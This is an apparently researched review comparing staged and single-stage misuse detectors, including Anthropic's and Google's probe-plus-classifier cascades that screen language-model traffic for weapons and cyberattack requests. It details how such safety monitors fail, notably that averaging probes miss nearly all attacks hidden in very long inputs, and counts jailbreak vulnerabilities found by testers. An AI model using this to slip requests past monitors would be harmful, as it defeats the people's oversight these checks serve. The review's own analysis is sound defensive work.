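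Classifiers trained on the same kind of data can still make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that, with such training, a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. The probe reads the monitored model's activations, while the separate classifiers read text, so using a different type of evidence may do more to reduce shared errors than using a classifier of a different size.

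Noumi and colleagues similarly recommend a second stage that comes from another provider, uses another kind of evidence, or is a rule that checks a property the first model can't fake. They call two differently worded prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". They don't report a measurement of this, and "one detector" is probably too harsh for prompts that ask for quite different things, but their general point fits the other evidence.

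Viola and Jones trained two more face detectors in a similar way to the original and combined the three by voting. At a threshold that allowed ten false detections in the whole test set, voting raised the share of faces found from 76.1% to 81.1%. At 167 false detections, voting made no useful difference, finding 93.7% of faces against 93.9% for the single detector. They called the improvement modest and, here too, blamed correlation between the detectors' errors.

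### What the gate misses is lost

The cascade's recall can't exceed the gate's, because the specialists receive only the exchanges that the gate escalates. In the example, the gate escalates 95 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges. If the right specialist recognises 90% of what it receives, the system catches 85.5% of the harmful exchanges, and even a perfect specialist couldn't raise that above 95%.

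Overlap between the two stages' misses helps recall. If the specialist would also have missed the five exchanges that the gate misses, the gate does not lower recall and the system still catches 90%. If the two never miss the same exchange, the system catches 85%. The possible loss is small here because both stages have high recall.

The stool test shows the same effect, though only ten of the patients had cancer. The first test found nine of them. The repeat found eight of those nine and also missed the tenth patient. Requiring two positives would have found 80% of the cancers, while multiplying the two recalls, 90% and 80%, gives 72%. The correlation between the tests was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without, so the two groups need separate figures. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, uses separate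 corrections for recall and for false positives.

Each extra stage lowers overall recall. Ten stages with 99% recall each keep 90% of the faces, but ten with 95% recall would keep only 60%. Viola and Jones therefore made the early stages of their face detector very permissive. They could adjust a first stage that looked at two features of an image patch so that it kept every face in their validation data, while still accepting 40% of the patches without one.

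Loosening the last stage can't make up for a strict gate. Viola and Jones point out that in their face detector, setting the final threshold as low as possible has the same effect as removing the final stage, and finding more faces then requires lowering the threshold of the stage before it. To catch more misuse in a similar cascade, a developer would have to let the gate escalate more traffic. That uses more computing power and sends the category-specific classifiers more benign exchanges that they could wrongly flag.

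### Comparing designs at equal recall

The fall from 39,900 false alarms to 2,000 overstates the gate's benefit, because the gated system also catches fewer harmful exchanges. Without a gate, raising the thresholds of the specialists or of a single-stage classifier would also reduce both false alarms and catches. A fair comparison would count each design's false alarms when it catches 85.5% of harmful exchanges.

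The answer depends on how the specialists' scores are distributed. For illustration, if the scores of benign and harmful exchanges followed two bell curves of equal width, raising a specialist's threshold until its recall fell from 90% to 85.5% would cut its false-positive rate from 0.01% to about 0.004%. Forty such specialists would raise about 16,100 false alarms a day, a 60% reduction without a gate.

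If the gate's errors are independent of the specialists' errors, the gated system raises one-eighth as many false alarms as the specialists with stricter thresholds. If the gate escalates half of the exchanges that fool the specialists, as in the third row of the table, the gated system raises 20,000 false alarms, more than the specialists with stricter thresholds. The two designs raise the same number when the gate escalates about 40% of those exchanges, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors.

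Real scores rarely follow a bell curve. Harmless exchanges that closely resemble misuse can score so high that a stricter threshold still flags most of them, and a gate that identifies them as harmless would then be more useful than this calculation suggests. Developers therefore have to measure the break-even point, but it exists for any system whose thresholds they can adjust.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the second stage did harm. Their task is to judge requests that come with an image, where the same words may be safe with one picture and unsafe with another. On one benchmark, a probe reading the small model SmolVLM2 caught 89% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged three of 117 safe ones, well within a limit of 5% for false positives. Adding a verifier removed all three false alarms but cut recall to 30%. The verifier was a poor judge on this benchmark, catching only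 35% of unsafe requests by itself. Anyone who looked at false alarms alone would have called the cascade a success. (The same images could appear in the training and test data, so the 89% is flattering.)

Viola and Jones compared face detectors at equal numbers of false detections, which serves the same purpose as fixing the recall. The comparison needs several such points because which detector does better can depend on the number of false detections. At ten false detections, an older detector by Rowley, Baluja and Kanade found 83.2% of faces and the Viola-Jones detector found 76.1%. At 31 false detections, the older detector found 86.0% and the Viola-Jones detector found 88.4%.

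### Saving computing power is a separate benefit

Staging can also be worthwhile when it removes no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues write the average cost per request of a cascade that escalates flagged items as:

cost of the gate + share of traffic escalated × cost of the second stage

This formula doesn't include overlap. In the 40-category example, a gate that escalates 5% of traffic cuts the specialists' classifications from 400 million a day to about 20 million. If the gate is a probe that adds almost no computation, the service uses about 95% less computing power in every row of the table, including the one where all 39,900 false alarms remain.

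Viola and Jones compared a single classifier that used 200 features of each patch with a cascade of ten stages that used 20 features each. The two were about equally accurate at every threshold, but the cascade was almost ten times faster because its first stage rejected most patches. Part of the single classifier's accuracy came from the cascade, because Viola and Jones trained the single classifier on difficult examples that the cascade had collected. Without the cascade, they noted, it would have been hard to choose which of the millions of patches without faces to train on. Staging may therefore improve a single-stage classifier by finding training data for it.

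More recent work on language models also suggests that escalating more cases can affect speed much more than accuracy. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests a pipeline that sends uncertain cases from a classifier that uses little compute to a second one that uses more. Widening the range of scores treated as uncertain changed the F-measure by only a few thousandths in four of the five domains reported. In the fifth, toxic language, the first classifier had an unusually low threshold, so the wider range sent most cases to the second classifier and raised the average time per case from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

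Sending more exchanges to the second stage does not always reduce errors. Kramár and colleagues found that their cascades had the lowest error when the probe passed only some exchanges to a language model, and that the error rose when it passed on more. Their measurements had large uncertainty, but the pattern makes sense if the probe is right about some exchanges that the larger model gets wrong.

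The saving also depends on which exchanges go to the second stage. A developer worried about missed attacks could escalate the exchanges that the gate classifies as benign, and act if either classifier flags one. This raises the maximum possible recall, but it adds the second stage's false alarms to the gate's and sends nearly all traffic to the classifier that uses more compute, since nearly all traffic is benign. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier implementation that counted detections as if it used this design, but counted compute as if it escalated only flagged requests. Its published figures would have shown a combination of high recall and low compute that no real system could achieve.

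## Do staged detectors beat single-stage ones on the same data?

Staged and single-stage detectors trained on the same data usually perform about equally well. The differences are bigger when a later stage can overrule the first, or when the detector gets better information about each event.

### A near tie on web attacks

*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attacks on a practice web shop. The detector reads events from Wazuh, an open-source program that collects security logs. A gate separates normal events from attacks, and a second classifier then assigns each attack to one of six types. The second classifier was trained only on attacks, so this is a labelling design like the pipeline detector, and the gate alone determines the number of false alarms.

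They also trained single-stage classifiers that chose directly between "normal" and the six attack types. All the models used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The cascade used LightGBM for its gate and a similar program, XGBoost, for its second stage.

| | Cascade | Single-stage (LightGBM) | Single-stage (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|
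| False alarms | 12 | 12 | not reported |
| Missed attack events | 131 | 143 | 174 |
| Macro F1 | 0.906 | 0.926 | 0.905 |

The F1 score of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes, so a class with 60 test events counts as much as one with 5,000.

Of the 9,232 test events, 8,021 were attacks and about 1,200 were normal, so twelve false alarms are a false-positive rate of about 1%. With so few false alarms, the detectors could tie even if their true false-positive rates differed by a few per thousand.

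Alboushy and colleagues prefer the cascade because a missed attack is worse than a false alarm. But the cascade caught only 12 more events out of 8,021, and one session with an attack tool can produce thousands of events, so missing 12 more need not mean missing another attacker. Switching the single-stage classifier from LightGBM to XGBoost changed the number of misses by 31, more than staging did. The single-stage models also used settings tuned for the cascade's stages, not for the seven-class task.

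The single-stage classifier's lead in macro F1 is just as fragile. About two thirds of it comes from one rare class, broken authentication, which has 60 test events. The published scores imply that the cascade wrongly gave this label to about 30 events, compared with about 14 for the single-stage classifier.

### Ten datasets, and a different kind of error

*Hierarchical Classification for Intrusion Detection System* (Uddin, Aryal and colleagues, 2024) reports a wider comparison, covering ten algorithms on ten datasets, with a staged detector that had the same three levels as the pipeline detector. It also found no significant difference in overall performance. However, the single-stage classifiers more often labelled attacks as normal, while the staged ones more often confused one attack with another. Uddin and colleagues consider that a clear advantage for staging, since an operator who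 gets the wrong label still gets an alarm.

They also describe an earlier study by Alin and colleagues, in which a two-level detector beat single-stage classifiers on four datasets. They caution that the detector was trained on only part of the data, so the result may depend on how the records were divided.

One reason a gate might miss fewer attacks is that a single-stage classifier picks the single most likely label. Suppose it assigns a record a 40% chance of being normal and a 30% chance of being each of two similar attacks. It labels the record normal, even though the total chance of an attack is 60%. A gate that treats all attacks as one class would flag the record.

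A single-stage classifier could do the same if it added up its attack probabilities before deciding. If both models estimated the same probabilities, they would flag the same records, including the same benign ones. Part of staging's apparent advantage may therefore come from a decision rule that needs no second stage, so a fair test would give the single-stage classifier this rule too. The effect could be larger with dozens of misuse categories, because the probability of harm can be spread over more labels.

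### The address's history mattered more

Alboushy and colleagues made a much bigger difference by giving the classifiers information about earlier events. At first, each classifier received 16 facts about a single event, such as the type of request and the response code. The researchers then added 12 facts about the previous 30 events from the same internet address, including the number of error responses and the attack techniques that Wazuh had recognised. A successful page request that looks ordinary by itself looks less ordinary after a run of errors from the same address.

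With this history, the gate's F1 rose from 0.705 to 0.967, and the second stage's rose from 0.586 to 0.914. Choosing between one stage and two never changed macro F1 by more than about 0.02. The scores come from different classification tasks, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the gains from adding history were much larger.

It is unclear how much of this would hold on a real network. Each address in the experiment produced only one kind of traffic, and the researchers used the address to assign the correct labels. All the normal traffic came from one script at one address. A model could therefore use the history to recognise particular machines instead of learning how attackers behave. Alboushy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their scores an upper bound. Testing on addresses that the model never saw in training would fix this, but it requires several independent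 sessions for each attack.

The type of classifier mattered too. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a linear probe does, gained only 0.03 at the gate, from 0.771 to 0.800. Without the history, it beat all four tree-based models.

### High scores without a baseline

Alani, Mauri and Damiani, in *A Two-Stage Cyber Attack Detection and Classification System for Smart Grids*, report scores that seem to strongly favour staging. Their detector protects electricity networks that exchange data with meters and control equipment. The gate reached an F1 of 0.9976, and the second stage, which classifies attacks into eight types, reached 0.9883.

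Alani and colleagues say they separated detection from classification to improve both speed and accuracy. But they trained no single-stage classifier on the same data, so their scores don't show whether the separation helped. A single classifier might also score 0.99 if the attacks in this dataset are easy to recognise. Their comparison with earlier detectors doesn't isolate the effect of the separation either, because those detectors used different datasets with different attacks.

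The gain in speed may come from using fewer inputs rather than from staging. Cutting the gate's inputs from 96 to 12 reduced the processing time per record from 13.7 to 6.1 microseconds and lowered F1 only to 0.9950. A single-stage classifier might also run faster with fewer inputs.

The scores don't describe a working cascade either, because the second stage, like the pipeline detector's, was tested only on true attacks and none of the gate's false alarms. Alani and colleagues also duplicated records to balance the classes before they split the data into training and test sets. Nearly half of the normal rows were copies, so many test records probably also appeared in the training set. The gate's published false-positive rate of 0.57% is therefore likely to be too low.

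### A language model that checks a scanner's alerts

In all of the staged detectors above, the later stages had to assign an attack label, but other proposed intrusion detection designs also let them choose "benign". In *A Novel Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System* (2018), the second and third classifiers both have this option, and the third also receives the outputs of the first two. All three classify every record, so the last one could correct missed attacks as well as false alarms, but the design saves no computing power.

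Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, tested a verifier in a related field, web vulnerability scanning. A scanner sends attack-like requests to a site and reports those whose responses suggest a weakness. A false alarm is a reported weakness that doesn't exist. The team prepared 200 cases on two deliberately insecure practice sites, with 87 real weaknesses and 113 harmless cases. The scanner Burp Suite flagged 70 of the real weaknesses and 21 of the harmless cases. For each flagged case, the system sent the request again and collected a new response, and a language model then judged the case.

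With the main prompt, the verifier removed 10 of the 21 false alarms but also wrongly rejected 16 of the 70 real findings. This lowered the false-positive rate from 18.6% to 9.7% and recall from 80% to 62%.

Six language models working alone found 95–100% of the weaknesses but flagged 50–85% of the harmless cases. The cascade raised far fewer false alarms than any of them but also found far fewer weaknesses. It ran the language model on only 91 cases instead of 200. Sun and colleagues don't compare the designs at equal recall, so a scanner with stricter settings might have done as well as the cascade.

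The verifier looks less impressive when the results are split by type of weakness. It rejected 10 of the 12 false reports of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a form or web address, but it also rejected 13 of the 18 real ones. Among all other reports, it rejected none of the nine false alarms and three of the 52 real findings. Most of its effect came from rejecting SQL injection reports, whether real or false. Sun and colleagues explain that a harmless request containing a fragment of SQL can trigger the same database error as a real attack, so the response may not contain the evidence needed to tell them apart.

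New evidence helped somewhat, as the verifier removed ten false alarms with it and seven when it read only the response the scanner had stored. Judging cases one by one worked better than judging them in groups. Burp Suite bundles related reports into about 30 alerts. A single verdict on each bundle removed at most nine false alarms and kept only 45 real findings, while separate verdicts kept 54.

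With a second scanner, ZAP, the verifier removed 8 of 27 false alarms but also removed 7 of 55 real findings. Those seven attacks had worked, but repeating their requests produced no visible output.

### Three stages can cost more and miss more

A verifier can remove few false alarms when the first classifier rarely raises any. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding malicious software in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. One detector asks a language model once how malicious a file is. The other has the model give a first verdict, criticise and refine it, and then choose the best report. The later stages can change the verdict to "benign", but every file goes through all three stages, so there is no gate.

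The full test set had 4,884 files, half of them malicious. The researchers also reported results for the 512 largest files, which are harder because some don't fit into a model's input. If a detector couldn't read a file, they counted it as benign. The table shows each result for one call first, then for three stages.

| Files and model | Malicious files missed | False-positive rate | Total cost |
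|---|---|---|---|
| All, GPT-5 nano | 7.2% → 10.5% | 0.5% → 0.3% | $3 → $58 |
| All, GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% → 9.5% | 0.0% → 0.1% | $9 → $101 |
| All, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.5% → 10.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | $7 → $32 |
| Large, GPT-5 nano | 36.7% → 30.1% | 1.2% → 1.2% | $2 → $9 |
| Large, GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% → 28.3% | 0.0% → 0.9% | $6 → $50 |
| Large, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.3% → 40.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | $5 → $15 |

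On the full set, the three-stage detector missed more malicious files than a single call with two of the three models, and it cost about 5 to 17 times as much. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues emphasise the large files, where the three-stage detector missed fewer malicious files with two of the three models, at three to eight times the cost. Some of Luna's improvement on large files probably came from reading more of them, since the three-stage version read 86% and the single call 70%.

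False alarms clearly fell only with GPT-5 nano on the full set, from about 12 files to 7. The other two models had almost none to remove. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues say the three-stage design dates from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which produced many false positives, and call it "vestigial" with current models. The comparison changes the prompts as well as the number of stages, so it can't isolate the effect of staging. It still suggests that developers should repeat the single-stage test whenever they upgrade the underlying model.

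### Letting a fast screen dismiss cases

*HydroJEV* screens water networks with a fast model called Jev, which assesses six hours of data in about a second. Jev can dismiss a case as harmless only if a set of hand-written rules agrees. The slower judge is a language model, which may also decide that the cause is harmless.

This arrangement can't produce more false alarms than sending every case to the language model, but the screen can miss attacks that the language model would have caught.

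In two tests of 200 cases each, the screen settled 69 and 76 cases, leaving the language model 35–38% fewer to judge. On a timed sample, the mean time per decision fell from 43.5 to 30.6 seconds. Macro F1 over four possible causes rose slightly, from 0.735 to 0.745 in the first test and from 0.549 to 0.565 in the second, which used events designed to resemble other causes. Despite that rise, the second test showed a serious loss in detection, as the number of its 50 attacks that received any kind of alarm fell from 20 to 15.

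Logistic regression, a single-stage classifier, outperformed the cascade in both tests. Trained on 200 labelled cases, it had macro F1 scores of 0.887 and 0.726 and took less than a millisecond per case. But it needs labelled examples, which water utilities rarely have for attacks. In the first test, its score fell to 0.227 when its training data excluded the type of event being tested, while Jev alone scored 0.644 without any training on such events.

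A separate experiment in the same paper used Jev to verify alarms raised by hand-written rules. The rules alone flagged 62 of 64 attacks and 11 of 43 harmless cases. Requiring Jev to confirm each alarm cut the false alarms to three, but the system then caught only 52 attacks. A trained single-stage classifier again did better, with a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless cases cleared) of 0.914, against 0.871 for the rules with Jev and 0.856 for the rules alone.

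### Where the gains came from

The tests of verifiers are the clearest evidence that a later stage can remove false alarms. The last two columns give a rough comparison with the imaginary AI service by applying each verifier's error rates to the alarms from the service's first classifier, which raises 10,000 false alarms a day and catches 90 harmful exchanges.

| First stage and verifier | False alarms removed | Real detections lost | Daily false alarms left on the service | Precision on the service |
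|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burp Suite and language model | 10 of 21 | 16 of 70 | about 5,200 | 1.3% |
| ZAP and language model | 8 of 27 | 7 of 55 | about 7,000 | 1.1% |
| Water-network rules and Jev | 8 of 11 | 10 of 62 | about 2,700 | 2.7% |

Precision starts at 0.9%, so every verifier improves it, but none cuts false alarms nearly as much as the twentyfold reduction in the earlier example, where errors were independent. The verifiers also lose between 13% and 23% of the real detections. These samples are too small for precise estimates. For example, Sun and colleagues estimate that their verifier would remove between 19% and 76% of Burp Suite's false alarms.

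Better input sometimes improved detection without an added classifier. Besides the address history, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested a program that decodes disguised code and discards irrelevant parts before the language model reads a file. If a large file was still too big, the model read its three most suspicious parts. On the large files, with a single call to DeepSeek V4 Flash, this preprocessing reduced the share of malicious files missed from 34.3% to 15.7% and raised the false-positive rate from zero to 0.9%. On the full set the benefit was small, and with GPT-5.6 Luna the detector missed slightly more malicious files.

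Staging itself mainly changed the amount of computation and the kind of error. The water-network screen settled about a third of cases alone, which saved about a third of the language model's work. Most of the web-attack test events were attacks, so the gate sent about 86% of the events to the second classifier and saved very little computation. The same gate would save much more on a service where nearly all traffic is benign.

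## Did staging cut false alarms at Anthropic and Google?

With staging, Anthropic's classifiers needed much less compute, but there was little visible effect on how often they refused requests. Google's cascade made fewer errors overall than either of its parts, though Google didn't publish a separate figure for false alarms. Both companies released their results in January 2026.

### How Anthropic's cascade reaches a verdict

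Anthropic's system screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues built the final version to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system's gate is a linear probe that scores every exchange, updating the score as the model writes.

Such a probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an unfinished one. Harmful exchanges often begin with harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to score those sentences as harmful would also flag harmless exchanges that begin the same way. The team therefore weighted training toward the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. In a harmless exchange, those tokens are the most likely to cause a false alarm, so training penalizes high scores on them most heavily. The team also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't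 trigger a flag.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds. Zero means harm is as likely as not, and a positive number means it is more likely than not. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero, and the probe gives the snake venom question a score of 1 (a 73% chance of harm) while the classifier gives it −2 (12%). The final score is −0.35, and the student gets an answer. If the probe's score were 3 (95%), the same classifier score would produce 0.75 and a refusal. The second classifier is a verifier with a limited veto, because the higher the probe's score is, the lower the classifier's score has to be to prevent a refusal.

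In December 2025 the team ran the system on live traffic in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score requests without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the imaginary service with 10 million exchanges a day would have 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags daily.

The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what it received, but staging didn't remove 545,000 false alarms. The probe's threshold can be that low only because escalated requests aren't automatically refused. A developer using the probe alone would set a much higher threshold, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they tested it that way.

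### Refusals fell before the cascade arrived

The team compared four systems. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Model guarded | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
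| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Probe followed by a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

Refusals nearly halved when a single exchange classifier, without a cascade, replaced the separate input and output classifiers. The two-stage cascade then lowered the rate by only 0.002 percentage points, or 200 refusals a day on the imaginary service. With the probe, there were 1,400 more refusals a day than with the two-stage cascade.

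Even the small improvement may have nothing to do with staging, because the exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 while the cascade's second stage used the newer Haiku 4.5. In several of the other comparisons, the guarded model also changed, and people may use Opus 4 for different work than Sonnet 3.7. The final system's increase could be due to its users as easily as to its probe.

The compute figures are easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which would lower the exchange classifier's figure from 150 to 50 before any staging. Adding a smaller first-stage classifier that used about a third as much compute, and escalating about 10% of traffic, lowered the figure to 27.8. The smaller classifier accounted for most of the remaining compute because it had to process everything. Replacing it with a probe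 removed nearly all of that compute. Staging with a probe therefore cut compute by a factor of about 14, from 50 to 3.5. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Testers found vulnerabilities at a lower rate in the final system than in the earlier ones, but the counts are small. They found one in 198,000 queries. At the two-stage cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so finding one is unremarkable. At the rate for the separate input and output classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The team also replaced four of the eight test questions and changed the payments to testers before it tested the cascades. Outside the paid programme, expert testers did find attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across questions.

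### Why a fixed flag rate hides the effect

The team chose thresholds that left little room for refusals to fall. It set both systems without a cascade to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT.

Under this rule, a classifier twice as good at distinguishing homework from weapons work would still refuse 0.1% of WildChat, because the team would lower its threshold until it reached that rate. The better classifier would miss fewer attacks. Differences in production refusals would then mostly reflect how much each model's traffic differs from WildChat.

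For the two-stage cascade, the team set the second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. A gate that lets nearly every attack through will probably also let through most of the harmless exchanges that resemble attacks, which are the ones a second classifier gets wrong. Such a gate keeps recall high but can't remove many false alarms.

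Anthropic hasn't published a direct test, which would run the same second classifier on the same traffic with and without the gate and compare false alarms at equal recall. The closest evidence is an offline experiment on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain weapons information. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat dataset, a probe followed by a classifier let through fewer attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute.

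This is indirect evidence that the combination could reduce false alarms. If a cascade catches more attacks at the same refusal rate, the developer can raise its threshold until recall returns to its previous level, and some harmless requests will no longer be refused. How many depends on the scores of those requests, which the experiment didn't measure.

The better accuracy comes from averaging two different classifiers, not from staging itself. A developer with unlimited computing power could average them on every exchange. The gate reduces the computing power needed by limiting the averaging to the exchanges it flags.

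### The fall from 0.38%

In its announcement, Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% with an earlier 0.38% and calls the change an 87% drop. The earlier figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a pair of input and output classifiers on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded model, a net increase of about 19 refused conversations.

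The two measurements differ in almost every other way. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, which can contain many exchanges, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. The earlier classifiers guarded an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and screened only for chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues also set looser thresholds, which allowed the system to flag up to 5% of single-question WildChat conversations and to add up to 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer ones.

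The same basic design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused only 0.073% of traffic in the four-system comparison. If the figures were comparable, about 93% of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% would have happened before Anthropic introduced the exchange classifier or the cascade.

The earlier work also shows that refusals can fall sharply without staging. Sharma and colleagues tuned their first prototype, which had no gate, to resist attacks, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They then greatly expanded the list of harmless topics from which they generated training examples, varied the examples more and recalibrated the thresholds, but kept the same list of prohibited weapons topics. The improved classifiers, still without a gate, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

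### Do the probe and the classifier make different mistakes?

On attempted attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's probe agreed less with a text-reading classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. This suggests that the probe and the classifier will each catch some attacks that the other scores too low, which helps explain why averaging worked. It is weak evidence about whether both will wrongly flag the same chemistry homework, because errors can overlap to a different degree on harmless cases, as they did in the bowel cancer tests.

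The probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them refused the same share of WildChat. The pharmacology student is therefore more likely than most users to need the second classifier to correct the probe, but the probe still has 55% of the weight in the final system.

### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade gives the probe two thresholds instead of one. The system treats a prompt as benign if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. If the score is between the two, a language model with a fixed set of instructions classifies the prompt.

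Someone might ask how attackers carried out the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, a common case study in security courses. If the probe gives the question a low score, the system lets it through without further review. If the score is very high, the system flags the question without a second check. For scores in between, the language model reviews the question and can clear it.

Three-way deferral therefore can't correct the probe's most confident false alarms, whereas Anthropic's cascade sends those to the second classifier too. Three-way deferral can also create false alarms. A probe with a single threshold in the middle of the range would clear all prompts that scored just below it, but under three-way deferral the language model examines those prompts and may flag some harmless ones. It may also catch attacks that the probe would have let through.

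To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system in which the language model classifies every prompt. They sort the prompts by probe score and work inwards from both ends, calculating how much the total error would change if the probe cleared the lowest-scoring prompts or flagged the highest-scoring ones. They then transfer prompts to the probe in the order that adds the least error per language model call saved. This produces a curve showing the lowest error available for each number of language model calls.

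"Error" here is a weighted average over nine test sets, four benign and five containing attacks:

combined error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on benign security questions. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks, or 25 points of false positives on benign security questions.

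Alone, the team's chosen probe had a combined error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. A cascade that deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either. (An appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting.) Deferring a random 8% would have reduced the probe's error only to about 2.59%, so the benefit must come from which prompts the cascade deferred.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The error bars are wide, and most overlap. They mainly reflect chance variation in training, since the team trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The team also chose the cascade's best setting from the test results, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. They considered this harmless because they varied only one parameter.

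### Fewer errors, but which ones?

Kramár and colleagues list false-positive rates for 16 classifiers but don't give one for the cascade, even in the appendices. The cascade's lower combined error could mean fewer false alarms, fewer missed attacks, or an improvement in one that outweighs a deterioration in the other.

Under these weights, a cascade could score better even if it raised far more false alarms. On the imaginary service, with 100 harmful exchanges a day, ten percentage points of missed attacks are ten exchanges, while one percentage point of false positives is about 100,000. A cascade could therefore catch ten more attacks a day, raise nearly 100,000 more false alarms, and still score better. That may be a sensible trade if the attacks are serious enough, but it would not cut false alarms.

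An earlier version of the analysis shows how much the weights matter. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which produced fewer false positives but what they considered far too many misses. These are the results for their chosen type of probe, without any second stage:

| Error | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
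| False positives, benign security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, multi-turn conversations | 39.4% | 26.3% |

Changing one number in the formula changed false positives by a factor of more than three. Any effect of the cascade on false alarms would have to be compared with what adjusting the same probe's threshold could achieve.

### Programmers and security professionals

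The false-alarm rates also depend heavily on the type of prompt. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, and Flash wrongly flagged 0.3%. On benign security questions, the rates were 6.7% for the probe and 14.1% for Flash. On longer harmless conversations about security, which the team wrote to resemble the build-up to an attack, the rates were 11.5% for the probe and 19.7% for Flash.

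So Flash, the second stage, raises fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary coding prompts but more on security questions. The percentages imply a test set of 149 security questions, of which the probe flagged 10 and Flash 21. The sample is small, but it suggests that deferring to Flash could reduce false alarms for programmers while increasing them for people who work in security. Flash classifies the prompts that score in the middle of the probe's range, and these probably include many security questions, because those are the hardest to tell from attacks.

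The low weight on security questions was deliberate. Kramár and colleagues wrote that flagging some of them is acceptable, but flagging ordinary traffic should almost never happen. This is reasonable for a general service, since few of its users ask about security, but it would not suit a security company whose staff use the model all day.

A later study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap with a probe that the AI company Reflection AI trained on its own model, Beam. At one fixed setting, the probe flagged 18 of 3,217 benign coding sessions (0.56%) and 43 of 750 benign security requests (5.73%). The rate was higher for security requests even though a single request is much shorter than a session and so gives the probe fewer chances to make a mistake.

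A language model can be a poor second stage for long sessions, where it might clear attacks that the probe had caught. Developers often pair the two on the assumption that the language model is more accurate. In the team's tests on long sessions in which a model used tools, the Reflection probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the best of three general-purpose language models caught 72.7%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the probe also flagged more benign passages, 10.8% against 7.2%, although the team had set each classifier to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions. On isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe when false positives had to be rare, so a language model can still be a good verifier for short questions.

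### Attacks in very long inputs

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, caused the worst failures in Google's study. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on attacks placed within very long ones. Prompts can be this long because Gemini can read about a million tokens at once, enough for several large code repositories.

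A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, and one that learned which tokens to weight most heavily missed 88%. Averaging dilutes the signal from a few suspicious tokens. For example, if 100 suspicious tokens sit among 900,000 ordinary ones, they make up about 0.01% of the average.

A cascade would not catch these attacks, because they score below the lower threshold. Flash alone missed only 6% of the attacks in long inputs, but a cascade would never send it most of them.

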